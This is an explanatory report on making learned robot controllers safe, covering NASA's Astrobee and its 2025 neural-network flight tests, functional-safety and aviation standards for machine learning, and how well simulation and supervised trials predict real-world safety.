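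Early in development, the Astrobee team committed to controlling safety hazards without software, which required more hardware. For example, flying glass could blind an astronaut, so the team covered, taped or recessed every exposed piece of glass on the robot. Fine screens keep hair out of the fans, and independent circuits cut the power to parts that overheat. The rule applied to Astrobee's own software, but the batteries' firmware still affected safety. The station programme had the team change its factory settings to remove a possible hazard at low voltage.

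NASA does not class Astrobee's software as safety-critical. Alexandrov and colleagues write that this relaxed many of the formal requirements for developing and verifying the software, and made it much easier to let visiting researchers ("guest scientists" in NASA's terms) modify it.

The team separates safety from mission assurance. Safety covers harm to the astronauts or the station. Mission assurance covers harm to the project, such as a broken robot or a collision that leads NASA to ground the fleet. Software may handle mission assurance, and Astrobee has programs that limit its speed, reject routes near forbidden zones and stop it for obstacles.

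Operators can therefore choose to turn off Astrobee's obstacle detection, a choice the warehouse robot's owner would not have. Astrobee can map obstacles with a depth camera and stop if one blocks its route. In normal operation on the station, the team leaves this mapping off, partly because it takes too much computing power and partly because the robot is slow and operators check that its path is clear. If the safety argument had relied on obstacle detection, turning it off would have removed an approved control.

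### Light, slow and soft

Because the safety argument for collisions cannot rely on software, it rests on three physical properties of the robot. An Astrobee has a mass of about 10 kilograms and is fitted with foam bumpers. Its fans are too weak to push it past about 2.1 metres per second, even along the longest straight run available, from the far end of the European laboratory to the windows of the Japanese one. This approach is closer to design for minimum risk than to counting backups, because the physical limits hold however many times the software fails.

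At 2.1 metres per second the robot carries about 22 joules of kinetic energy, and at 0.5 metres per second only 1.25. The bumpers are 13 millimetres thick. If a robot of mass $m$ and speed $v$ stops over a distance $d$, the average force is

$$F_{\text{avg}} = \frac{m v^2}{2d}$$

For the full thickness of the bumper, this gives about 96 newtons at the lower speed and 1,700 at the higher. The peak force is larger, especially when one corner takes the whole load. The team designed the bumpers to keep the peak below 556 newtons at 0.5 metres per second. They tested this by mounting bumpers on a sled and using rubber bands to launch it into a metal plate. They also began testing every bumper in a press after finding that the supplier's foam varied in stiffness.

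NASA assumes that an astronaut pushing off from a surface exerts a force of 556 newtons, roughly the weight of a 57-kilogram person, and the station's windows have to withstand it. Each window typically has two thick pressure panes that hold the air in, with a thinner protective pane on either side. Alexandrov and colleagues calculated that the robot's worst possible impact would stay below 2,700 newtons, which would risk cracking the inner protective pane but not a pressure pane. They also showed that the robot could not break through an aluminium wall panel 1.6 millimetres thick.

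A cracked protective pane could end the project, though it would not endanger the crew. For mission assurance, the team therefore added a separate speed sensor that cuts the propulsion above 0.5 metres per second. At the 0.6 newtons of thrust the designers specified, a 10-kilogram robot would reach that speed in about eight seconds, over roughly two metres. Cutting the thrust does not stop Astrobee, which keeps drifting in weightlessness until it hits something, so the drift has to be harmless.

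The argument is weakest for people. Astronauts move much faster than the robot, and one could fly into it and strike an eye socket on a corner. The team found no practical way to prevent this through design. It rounded and padded the robot, added lights and sounds to signal its presence, and had its flights mentioned in the daily crew conference. On that basis, the station programme formally accepted the remaining risk. The 556-newton limit, which was never meant to show that a collision would be painless, is eleven times the force ISO allows for its weakest class of industrial robot. Astrobee's top speed is about eight times that class's speed limit.

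### Commissioning in steps

After the robot passed its safety reviews, the team still had to test how well it could fly. During 2019, they put the first Astrobee through a series of activities in orbit, and scheduled repeat sessions because they expected problems. Astronauts first switched on and checked the hardware. They then carried the robot around the Japanese laboratory by hand so that its cameras could collect images for a map, and carried it again to test whether its software could determine its position. The robot flew by itself only after these steps, in increasingly complicated manoeuvres that ended with an approach to its dock.

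The last tests included deliberate interference, which the warehouse plan lacked. When an astronaut pushed the hovering robot, it resisted and steadied itself. It held its position when an astronaut partly covered its navigation camera, and when an astronaut moved into its path, it detected the obstruction and stopped.

Guest software goes through a shorter sequence. Researchers test their program in NASA's simulator, then on a duplicate robot at the Ames Research Center in California. The duplicate floats on a cushion of gas over a very flat granite table, so it can slide in two directions and turn but cannot move freely in three dimensions. Teams at two other NASA centres review the detailed plan for each session before the Astrobee team sends the program to the station. NASA allows a "primary" guest program to command the robot, while a "secondary" one can only read its data.

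By 2025, the Astrobee team had run more than 165 sessions in orbit, operating the robot for over 1,200 hours. Astronauts took part in only about 220 of those hours, so the record is better evidence that the robot works unattended than that it behaves well around people. Because faults were frequent, most guest scientists let NASA's operators command the robot.

### February 2025: a network that suggests a route

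In *Flight Validation of Learning-Based Trajectory Optimization for the Astrobee Free-Flyer*, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) report what they believe was the first use of learning-based control on the International Space Station. In this Stanford experiment, on 13 February 2025, a neural network helped a conventional solver plan routes more quickly but never controlled the thrusters.

The solver, called GuSTO, looks for an efficient motion that the robot can physically carry out and that stays clear of obstacles. Turning and avoiding obstacles make the problem hard to solve directly, so GuSTO starts with a rough guess at the whole route, solves a simplified version of the problem around that guess, uses the answer as its next guess, and repeats until the route settles. Each round takes time on slow space computers, and a good first guess can save many rounds.

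The team had GuSTO solve sample problems on the ground and trained a small network to predict its answers. In orbit, the network received the start and the goal and produced a complete route, which the solver used as its first guess. The researchers compared this with the solver's ordinary starting guess:

| Type of motion | Rounds with the ordinary guess | Rounds with the network's guess | Change |
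|---|---|---|---|
| Movement without turning or obstacles | 2,096 | 2,357 | +12% |
| Movement with rotation | 634 | 254 | −60% |
| Familiar obstacles | 4,182 | 2,106 | −50% |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 | 3,065 | +7% |

The network helped with the kinds of problem it had trained on and slightly slowed the solver on others. Its only inputs were the start and the goal, so it could not account for an obstacle in a new place.

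The network's poor guesses did little harm. Every run still produced a route that the robot could fly. With unfamiliar obstacles, the final route scored about 12% worse on the solver's objective, mostly because the solver passed the obstacle on the other side. This is a stricter version of the propose-and-check pattern from the previous section, because the solver does not favor routes close to the network's. But the obstacles existed only in software, so the experiment did not test whether the robot could avoid a real object, let alone a moving astronaut.

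### May 2025: a network that commands the thrust

The US Naval Research Laboratory gave its network a much larger role. On 27 May 2025, the network replaced the part of Astrobee's software that calculates how hard to push and turn. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) write that, to their knowledge, this was the first time reinforcement learning had controlled a free-flying robot in space (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*). The preparation took about three months.

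The training is the subject of Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*. The network received the robot's velocity and rotation, and its distance and angle from the goal. It produced three numbers for force and three for torque. It had only two hidden layers of 64 units each, because it had to fit into less than a megabyte of memory on the robot. The reward for position had the form

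$$r = w\left(1 - \tanh\frac{e}{e_0}\right)$$

where $e$ is the distance from the goal, $e_0$ is the error that Astrobee's software tolerates, 10 centimetres, and $w$ is a constant. A similar term rewarded pointing the right way, and a penalty discouraged high speed. At 10 centimetres from the goal the robot earned 24% of the maximum for position, and at 30 centimetres only half a percent.

A controller that starts far from its goal therefore has little to learn from. This may be why a version trained on widely varied goals from the beginning succeeded in only about 10% of simulated trials. A version trained through a curriculum of 22 levels succeeded in about 92%. The curriculum started all 10,000 simulated robots on the same half-metre move. As they improved, it varied the goal's orientation, then its position, and then the robot's mass, since nobody knew whether the robot in orbit would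 be carrying equipment.

The researchers then moved the learned controller to NASA's simulator, which runs the same control code as the real robot. It completed its moves but drifted sideways and turned more than Astrobee's normal controller (the baseline). It did the same on the granite table, where it stayed within the permitted error. It also coped with the added mass of a robotic arm.

The learned controller had about seven minutes in orbit. An astronaut had set up the robot but did not help during the flight. The robot left its dock, turned 20 degrees one way and then the other, moved forward half a metre and positioned itself to dock. The first docking attempt failed. The robot's error-detection software found that the position error had passed a preset limit and automatically switched to the baseline controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then ordered another approach,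 and the learned controller docked the robot while the radio link was down. It carried out eight manoeuvres in total, counting both approaches and both docking attempts.

The switch is an example of the Simplex arrangement described earlier. It worked the one time it was needed, though that may have been luck. Chapin and colleagues could not establish what caused the failure, but they suspect that the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong. The baseline controller uses the same estimate, so a worse error could have made both controllers fail. When the software detects that the estimate is unreliable, it shuts off the thrust and lets the robot drift, which is acceptable only because the robot is light, slow and soft.

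Eight manoeuvres are also too few to say how reliable the controller is. If each had an independent 92% chance of success, as in simulation, a run of eight would include at least one failure about half the time. The flight does show that a controller trained entirely in simulation can work in orbit, but the learned controller flew less accurately than the baseline. It also did not clearly cope better with changes in mass. When Stewart and colleagues removed about 7 kilograms from the simulated robot, both controllers' paths changed by similar amounts.

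The researchers argue for learning because they hope it will eventually let them train controllers in minutes or hours for jobs that now take specialists days to plan, such as handling an unknown object with a robotic arm. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning cannot yet be formally verified the way traditional spacecraft control can.

### How much authority each network had

| | Stanford | Naval Research Laboratory |
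|---|---|---|
| Network's output | A first guess at a route | Force and torque throughout the flight |
| Who or what could overrule it | The solver, on every route | Error detection and human operators |
| Likely result of a bad output | A slower plan or a costlier route | The wrong movement, until something intervenes |
| Benefit shown in orbit | Up to 60% fewer rounds of computing | None over the baseline |

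In the Stanford experiment, the solver checked every route before the robot moved, whereas the Naval Research Laboratory's software reacted only after the robot had strayed too far from its intended position. Stanford's approach is the better starting point for a team that wants a useful result from a network it cannot verify. However, it requires a solver that can already do the job, and the Naval Research Laboratory is interested in jobs for which good conventional software may not exist.

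Both networks could fly under the same physical protections because the bumpers and weak fans limit the damage equally well whether a network suggests a route or commands the thrust. Heavier machines may not have this advantage.

### What the other flying robots add

The Japanese space agency, JAXA, made a similar choice for Int-Ball2, a spherical flying camera that reached the station in 2023. It is 20 centimetres across and has a mass of about 3 kilograms. Its soft shell and limited thrust are the main protection against collisions, so JAXA can update its software and let outside programmers use it without changing what keeps it safe. The German space agency's CIMON, built by Airbus, is a 5-kilogram sphere that talks with astronauts. Its speech software runs on computers on Earth, and safety requirements limited how nimbly it could move.

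The three teams drew many of the same lessons from building and operating their robots. Safety has to shape the hardware from the start, because it affects even basic choices such as the battery. JAXA could not find a battery small and safe enough for Int-Ball2, so it had one developed. CIMON's team found that early agreement with the safety board made the rest of development smoother.

Ground tests also missed problems. The first Int-Ball, which flew in 2017, had fans too weak to cope with the station's ventilation. Navigation has remained difficult because astronauts often move bags and equipment, which makes maps out of date. Early Astrobees sometimes lost track of their position so badly that an astronaut had to carry them back to the dock. A learned controller that relies on the same position estimate will have the same problem, however well it was trained.

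Supervision from the ground is also slow. Under JAXA's procedures, an operator often needs one to three minutes to send Int-Ball2 a simple command and confirm that the robot has carried it out. That delay is acceptable for correcting a poor camera angle, but an astronaut drifting towards the robot would reach it long before the operator could respond.

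## Why do spacecraft and industrial safety rules fit learned software poorly?

The Astrobee team got two neural networks into orbit by arranging the robot's hardware so that NASA's reviewers never had to judge whether a network was safe. Makers of heavier robots usually need to include some software in their safety argument, and the rules for such software date from a time when people wrote all of it. Those rules assume that behaviour follows from written requirements, that reviewers can read the code and measure how much of it the tests run, and that backups fail independently. They also assume that the machine doesn't change after approval, that it works in a known setting among trained people, and that stopping is safe. A learned controller makes all of these assumptions harder to justify, although some were already doubtful for conventional machines.

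### Two kinds of fault

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its safety functions working correctly. It includes the scanner that triggers the warehouse robot's protective stop, but not the weak gearing that caps the robot's speed, because nothing has to work for the cap to hold. The main standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general. ISO 13849 is a similar standard for the control systems of machinery, including robots.

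Both standards separate random hardware faults from design faults, which engineers also call systematic failures. If a brake relay on one robot sticks after four years, that is a random hardware fault. Engineers can estimate how often this happens from the records of thousands of relays, and adding a second relay makes it much less likely to matter. If someone calculated the scanner's stopping distance for an empty robot, that is a design fault, and every loaded robot will stop too late every time. Adding a second scanner with the same setting won't help, because only a change to the design removes the fault.

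For random hardware faults the standards set numerical targets, called safety integrity levels (SIL) in IEC 61508 and performance levels (PL) in ISO 13849. These are the bands for safety functions that a machine uses often or continuously:

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | – | PL a |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 | PL b and PL c |
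| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | SIL 4 | – |

ISO's 2011 robot standard made performance level d (PL d) the default for industrial robots. At that level, a protective stop must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running.

Design faults have no failure rate that engineers can look up, so the standards control them by regulating how people work. Higher safety levels require stricter reviews, coding rules and tests. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), considers how this approach applies to machine learning. It describes a robust body of knowledge on avoiding design faults in conventional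 software, and explains that machine learning is developed differently, with data providing much of what a specification normally would.

A network that fails to recognise a crouching worker has a design fault, since it will fail again if it receives the same image. But nobody can predict which images it will fail on, so one option is to treat the misses as random and estimate their rate. If a detector misses one person in 1,000 and the robot meets ten people an hour, it misses someone every 100 hours on average. If each miss counts as a dangerous failure, the detector must miss people 10,000 times less often to reach PL d. TR 5469 describes this statistical treatment as relatively novel, and the estimated rate holds only if the test images resemble the images the robot receives at work.

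### From a requirement to a line of code

Aviation has the most developed rules for controlling design faults in software. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept the DO-178C standard, which the American body RTCA published in 2011. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

Developers begin with what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for the software, and break these down until they are detailed enough to program from. They record the links between requirements, code and tests in both directions. A reviewer can then check that every requirement has code and a test, and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement, since code that doesn't may do something nobody asked for.

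Developers also measure how much of the code their tests run. Suppose the warehouse robot's program brakes if the robot is moving and either the scanner detects something or the bumper registers a touch. At level C, the tests have to run every statement, which a single test can do here. At level B, they must also cover both outcomes, braking and not braking, which takes two tests. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own, which takes four well-chosen tests out of eight possible combinations. If some code never runs during the tests, the developers have missed a test or a requirement, or they have code they don't need.

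We learn almost nothing about a neural network from these measurements. Its program is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds numbers, and processing one camera image runs nearly all of it. The network could reach full coverage on its first test and still fail to recognise a child. Counting the network's internal units as branches would instead require too many tests. The controller that flew Astrobee in May 2025 had 128 hidden units. A network of that size whose units are either on or off could have up to $2^{128}$ patterns, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, which is more than any test programme could cover.

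Requirements are also hard to trace through learned software. A reviewer could trace the Naval Research Laboratory's wish for low speeds to the penalty in the reward, but not to the numbers in the finished network that slow the robot down. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote in a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next, as developers do for conventional systems.

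Some requirements are hard to write. TR 5469 uses the example of detecting every pedestrian on a road, which requires someone to define a pedestrian and decide whether the definition covers a person in a wheelchair. Training examples can stand in for the missing definition, but then nobody has a list to check the examples against.

Protections inside a network are also hard to separate. NASA's panels could examine each of Astrobee's interactions with the crew and the station independently, because the screens over its fans have no effect on its bumpers. But if engineers add pictures of crouching workers to a network's training set, they may change how well it recognises people carrying boxes, so they would have to test for both again.

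The older method checks code against requirements that may themselves be wrong. For example, the stopping distance calculated for an empty robot could pass every review. Conventional methods can also reduce performance. Chapin and colleagues explain that spacecraft makers prefer simple linear controllers, which they can analyse mathematically, and accept that a large spacecraft may take tens of minutes to hours to turn.

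### Copies with the same blind spots

Two-fault tolerance on the space station and duplicate channels in a factory both rely on backups that fail for different reasons. Suppose a robot runs three copies of one trained network on three computers and acts on the majority vote. If a memory fault corrupts one copy, the other two outvote it. But if the network can't recognise someone in a yellow vest, all three copies will miss that person, and the vote won't catch the error. The copies protect against random hardware faults, but TR 5469 cites findings that deep networks are not very vulnerable to these.

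Voting over successive camera frames has a similar weakness, because a person who is hard to recognise in one frame usually looks much the same a thirtieth of a second later.

Separately developed versions of a program do better than copies, but less well than engineers once hoped. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 conventional programs written separately to one specification and ran each on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. As Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) summarises it, different people sometimes made the same mistake. Interest in the method has revived because language models make extra versions cheap to produce, though versions from one model may well share that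 model's mistakes.

A simple calculation shows why separate training is not enough. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a newly trained network misses a person in a given situation. It is high for some situations and low for others. If two networks are trained separately, the probability that both miss the same person, averaged over all situations, is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

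When two networks find the same situations hard, they are more likely to miss the same person than they would be if their misses were independent. Suppose each network misses 10% of people in the hardest 1% of situations and nobody in the rest. Each then misses one person in 1,000 overall, so if their misses were fully independent, both would miss one person in a million. Because the misses all fall in the same hard situations, both miss one person in 10,000, a hundred times as many, even if their misses are independent within those situations.

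TR 5469 suggests reducing the overlap by varying the teams, training data, labelling rules, problem formulation and sensors. Changing the sensor is probably the most useful, because a laser scanner still works when it is too dark for a camera. Networks trained separately on different data can still make correlated errors, so a developer should measure how often two detectors miss the same person rather than multiply their separate miss rates.

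### A fixed machine among trained people

Approval under the older rules applies to a particular configuration. When engineers change conventional software, they can often work out which functions the change affects and retest only those. Retraining can change every number in a network, so they may have to retest everything. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement moves a learned function away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Its example classification allows learning during operation only where the learned component cannot affect a safety function.

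The conditions around a network can change even after the network is frozen. Data drift is a change in the inputs, for example because the warehouse installs new lamps or a supplier replaces a sensor. Concept drift is a change in the correct output for the same input. If the owner raises the robot's top speed, a separation of one metre may become too short, even though the sensor measures it exactly as before. Conventional machines can go wrong in the same way, but an engineer can look up the one-metre setting and correct it.

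The rules also depend on who is nearby. ISO's robot standard does not cover places open to the public, and Astrobee flies among a small, trained crew. NASA and IEC 61508 both rank informing people last among the ways to reduce risk. It does little to protect people on a pavement, who have never agreed to be near the robot and won't have read its manual.

Adding a trained supervisor only partly solves the problem. In an example from TR 5469, an automated car is driving slowly because it has detected black ice. The driver, who is licensed and alert but can't see the ice, loses patience and takes over, which makes the situation more dangerous.

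### When stopping is not safe

Industrial safety rules rely heavily on the fact that stopping is nearly always safe for a factory arm. Aviation could never rely on stopping, because an airliner has to keep flying after most failures. In shared spaces, braking is enough for a warehouse robot but not for a humanoid that has to keep its balance, and stopping a car on a railway crossing increases the danger.

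The difference affects how much a designer must prove. If stopping is safe, a small, simple circuit can stop the machine. If the machine has to step back, sit down or pull over, its safety function must determine where the machine is and what is around it. In a busy setting that often requires learned perception, which brings back all of the earlier problems.

### Approaching the station in steps

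Spacecraft operators have long brought dangerous machines close to people in stages. In May 2012 SpaceX's uncrewed Dragon capsule became the first commercial spacecraft to reach the International Space Station. A collision could have killed the station's crew, so NASA had SpaceX prove the capsule's abilities at a distance first.

Early in the flight, the capsule fired its thrusters in an abort manoeuvre and showed that it could drift with them off. On 24 May it passed about 2.5 kilometres below the station while the crew checked that it obeyed their commands. NASA's managers reviewed the results before allowing it closer. On 25 May it climbed towards the station, pausing at a series of hold points, including ones at about 250 and 30 metres. At each, the flight controllers made a go/no-go decision. At around 250 metres the astronauts confirmed that it would retreat and then hold on command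 before it came any nearer.

The plan also allowed for unexpected problems. When the capsule's laser sensors picked up stray reflections from the Japanese laboratory, the controllers backed the capsule away and narrowed the sensors' field of view before trying again. The capsule eventually stopped about 10 metres from the station, where an astronaut caught it with the robotic arm.

Much of this also applies in a warehouse or on a street. The owner of the warehouse robot can test the stop button with a dummy at three metres, then at one metre, before an attendant stands there. The owner can also schedule decision points while it is still easy to back out. As with the capsule, a problem at one point should send the robot back a step without ending the programme.

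Spacecraft safety rules rely on orbital motion, which is predictable enough for engineers to calculate where the capsule would go if its thrusters failed at any point on the route. On an approach from below, it would drift down and ahead of the station. A robot in a narrow aisle has no such natural escape. A successful abort was also strong evidence that the next one would work, because the same thrusters would do the same job in almost the same conditions. When a learned controller stops for a dummy, the test shows that the brakes and the button work, but it is much weaker evidence that the controller will detect a child behind a pallet.

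The repair SpaceX made during the approach would also be harder to copy with a learned controller. SpaceX changed one setting whose effect its engineers understood. Retraining a network to ignore reflections could change its other behaviour, and the robot might then have to return to the first hold point. Staffing differs as well, because a control room full of specialists watched a single capsule for a few days, and nobody will pay for that on every trip by twelve warehouse robots.

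### Why Astrobee's protection does not scale

The simplest way to avoid these difficulties is to make the machine, like Astrobee, too light, slow and soft to do serious harm. This soon stops working as mass and speed increase, because kinetic energy rises with both. The table compares Astrobee at its top speed with a 65-kilogram humanoid at a brisk walk and a 2,000-kilogram car at 40 kilometres per hour. The fourth column applies the two-mass collision model from the contact limits to a 70-kilogram person who is free to move. The last column gives the padding each machine would need to stop against a wall with an average force of 556 newtons, the astronaut's push that NASA uses as a benchmark.

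| | Speed | Kinetic energy | Energy absorbed in hitting a free person | Padding needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrobee, 10 kg | 2.1 m/s | 22 J | 19 J | 4 cm |
| Humanoid, 65 kg | 1.5 m/s | 73 J | 38 J | 13 cm |
| Car, 2,000 kg | 11.1 m/s | 123,000 J | 4,200 J | 222 m |

The car's kinetic energy somewhat overstates its danger, because the car keeps most of that energy when it knocks a person forward. The collision still involves more than 200 times the energy of a collision with Astrobee, and this reduction doesn't apply when the person is pinned against a wall. The car would have to travel at about half a kilometre per hour to carry only 22 joules.

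The humanoid would match Astrobee's energy at 0.8 metres per second, a slow walk. But if it falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, gravity adds about 510 joules, seven times the energy it has when walking. A speed limit doesn't reduce the energy added by a fall, so a humanoid's designer has to prevent the fall or keep people out of the area where it could land.

Physical limits cannot be the main protection for the car. Its safety has to come from detecting people early and braking or steering in time, so the safety argument must include software, which Astrobee's designers kept out of theirs.

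### Keeping learning out of the safety function

The more established response to this mismatch is to keep the old rules and exclude learned software from anything they govern. The network controls the robot's movement, while a conventional scanner and brake circuit protect people. TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

The report grades uses of AI by how close they come to a safety function. At level D, engineers have isolated the AI so that it cannot influence a safety function, and the existing standards apply as they are. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. Levels A and B cover AI that works within the safety system or helps to develop it.

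At Level C, the clean separation between learned software and the safety function often fails, because a learned controller can change how often the robot needs its protective stop. Suppose the stop fails once in 10,000 uses. If a conventional controller triggers it once a day, it will fail about once in 27 years. If a learned controller drives more aggressively and triggers it 50 times a day, it will fail about once in 200 days, even though the stop itself is just as reliable. An owner who keeps learning out of the safety function should therefore still count protective stops at every stage.

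Isolation can also remove much of the benefit of using a network. TR 5469 warns that if the limits on the network are too simple and tight, the system ends up behaving like the limiter. A laser scanner that stops for any solid object works well for a slow robot in an aisle. A car that did the same would brake for every blown leaf, and it would still miss whether a child on the kerb is about to step out. That is the most important thing to know about the child, and no conventional program judges it well.

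### Writing requirements for learned safety functions

The other response is to let learned software perform safety functions and write new rules for it. Supporters can point to hazards that conventional sensors handle badly. EASA argues that some uses of AI improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not, but that introducing AI must not lower the level of safety expected in aviation.

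TR 5469 sorts components into three classes by how well existing safety standards cover them. Class I components can follow those standards. For class II, engineers can fill the gaps with extra methods, such as larger statistical tests and runtime monitors. For class III, nobody knew a sufficient set of methods when the report came out. One system can contain several classes. The code libraries that multiply a network's numbers may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. The developer has to decide between II and III by judging whether the extra methods reduce the risk enough.

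TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs developers but doesn't bind them. ISO and the IEC are preparing a firmer successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it, according to the British standards body BSI. Part 1 will contain requirements. It covers both AI within safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from a machine run by AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, so it allows for both replies. The series was still in draft in 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives worked examples, closed on 11 April.

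Engineers who exclude learning can fairly object that the new rules require evidence nobody yet knows how to produce for a class III network. Those who want new rules can fairly answer that exclusion doesn't help with a machine that must recognise people to be safe, and that its designers will use learned perception even without a standard. Exclusion is clearly the better choice for the warehouse robot, because a scanner and a low speed can keep people safe, but it isn't an option for a car.

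### What Europe's aviation regulator will accept

EASA has gone further than most regulators in writing rules for learned software, working in stages. In the second issue of its guidance, from March 2024, EASA acknowledges that existing assurance methods are not adapted to learning and adds "learning assurance", which covers how developers choose their data, train the model and check that it works on new data.

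It also ranks applications by authority. At level 1, the software assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. At level 2, the software may act, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At level 3, the software acts with only remote monitoring or with no person involved. The second issue covers only the first two levels.

EASA also limits the use of learned components according to the harm a failure could do. At first, it will accept networks trained on labelled examples only in components below the two most critical grades, which correspond to DO-178C's levels A and B. For networks that learn from unlabelled data, it will accept only the lowest grade that still affects safety. Aircraft designers can sometimes build a component to a lower grade if an independent backup shares its job, but EASA does not allow this for the parts of a learned component. That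 seems wise, because networks often fail on the same inputs. EASA says it will revisit the limits as experience grows.

The second issue left reinforcement learning, the method behind the Naval Research Laboratory's Astrobee controller, for a later update. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning and level 3 applications. Comments closed on 12 August. Work on binding rules is proceeding separately. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation.

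Industry committees are writing the detailed methods, and they too are taking learning techniques one at a time. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a planned standard for building aircraft systems with machine learning, which the two bodies then hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists June 2027 as the target for a study of what that standard lacks for reinforcement learning. A company with a controller trained by trial and error may therefore have EASA's final guidance before the industry has agreed on how to meet it. Until the industry agrees, the company will have to persuade the regulator largely with its own tests.

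## What do tests and supervised trials show?

Developers usually test a learned controller in six settings, each closer to real use than the last. The table lists them in order for the warehouse robot.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Result that should block progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failures across thousands of varied situations | Problems the simulator leaves out | A collision that the safety functions should have prevented |
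| Hardware-in-the-loop | Delays and crashes on the robot's own computer | Wheel slip, dirty lenses, real contact | A protective stop that starts later than the safety calculation assumes |
| Closed site | Real braking, sensing and contact forces, using dummies | How people react when they don't expect the robot | Contact with a dummy, or failure to detect a required test object |
| Shadow mode | Where the controller's choices differ from the driver's in real use | What would have happened next | A command to keep going when a person was in the way |
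| Supervisor present | How people and the robot react to each other | How safe the robot would be alone | A dangerous mistake, even if the supervisor catches it |
| Remote support | Whether the robot stops and asks for help when it should | Mistakes for which it never asks for help | Continued movement after the radio link fails |

When a later test exposes a problem, developers should add that situation to the earlier tests, where they can repeat it cheaply and without risk.

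### How well simulation predicts reality

The sim-to-real gap arises because simulators approximate friction and contact, produce cleaner images than a real camera, and leave out whatever their designers didn't think of. Randomised training, in which engineers vary the simulated conditions, helps only with the properties they vary and only across the range they choose. If the simulated floor ranges from dry to damp, the controller gets no practice on spilled oil. Camera position also matters, since *RoboLab* (2026) found that robot policies were highly sensitive to shifts in the camera on the robot's wrist.

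Developers also need to know whether simulated results predict real ones. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three learned policies in simulation and on a real robot arm. In some trials the arm worked in a cluttered scene, and in others it had to open a drawer without knocking over an object in the way. The researchers also varied the target's appearance and position. They ran 30 simulated and 30 real trials for each of the 12 combinations of policy and conditions, 720 in all.

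| Rate compared across the 12 combinations | Correlation between simulated and real results |
|---|---|
| Task completed | 0.91 |
| Task completed safely | 0.88 |
| Safety rule broken | 0.09 |

A correlation of 1 means that the simulated and real rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they show no such pattern. Simulation ranked the three policies correctly for safe completion under all four sets of conditions. But it did not predict how often a policy would break a safety rule, which is what the warehouse owner most needs to know. Simulation was still useful for finding mistakes, because the same kinds appeared in simulation and in reality.

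Some of the disagreement between the simulated and real results may be due to chance. In 30 trials, a policy that breaks a rule 20% of the time in the long run will usually break it between 7% and 33% of the time. The researchers matched the real scenes to the simulated ones only approximately, and a person judged the real trials while software judged the simulated ones. The real trials also took place in a laboratory, so the gap between simulation and a busy warehouse is probably larger.

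Other comparisons give mixed results, even for task success. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real pick-up tasks. *X2Real* (2026) also reports 0.96 for general manipulation, but only 0.74 across all its tasks. Success rates can still differ widely when the correlation is high. In a dish-stacking task in *SimFoundry* (2026), the correlation across policies was 0.88, yet one policy succeeded every time on the real robot and only 34% of the time in simulation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cautions that such agreement holds only for the policies and measures tested.

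A robot can also score well on safety by doing very little. In Peng and colleagues' larger simulated benchmark, policies not trained on its tasks broke no rule in 78% to 83% of trials, largely because they often never touched the objects. When they did touch them, they broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. Counting only completed tasks is misleading too, because 6% to 21% of the trained policies' successes involved a broken rule. In *SAFESTAGE*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "unsafe success". In their example, a robot moves a coffee can onto a plate as instructed, but a bottle standing on the can falls off.

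### Testing real hardware

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the robot's own computer to a simulator, which supplies artificial sensor signals and receives the motor commands. Because the simulation runs in real time, the test shows whether the computer can keep up. If it can't, the robot reacts late and needs more distance from people than its designers allowed for. Engineers can also disconnect a sensor or overload the computer without endangering anyone.

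In closed-site tests, the whole robot moves and dummies stand in for people. The choice of dummies matters because standard test objects represent adults better than children. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) took three service robots from controlled tests to public places in Germany. For a litter-collecting robot, they built test objects representing a five-year-old standing and squatting, a hiking pole and the shiny leg of a charcoal grill. The robot's camera missed the grill leg. Its only safety function for detecting people was its bumper, so the team also drove it into force sensors. They noted that under remote control, the robot moved faster than in autonomous mode and exceeded the acceptable force.

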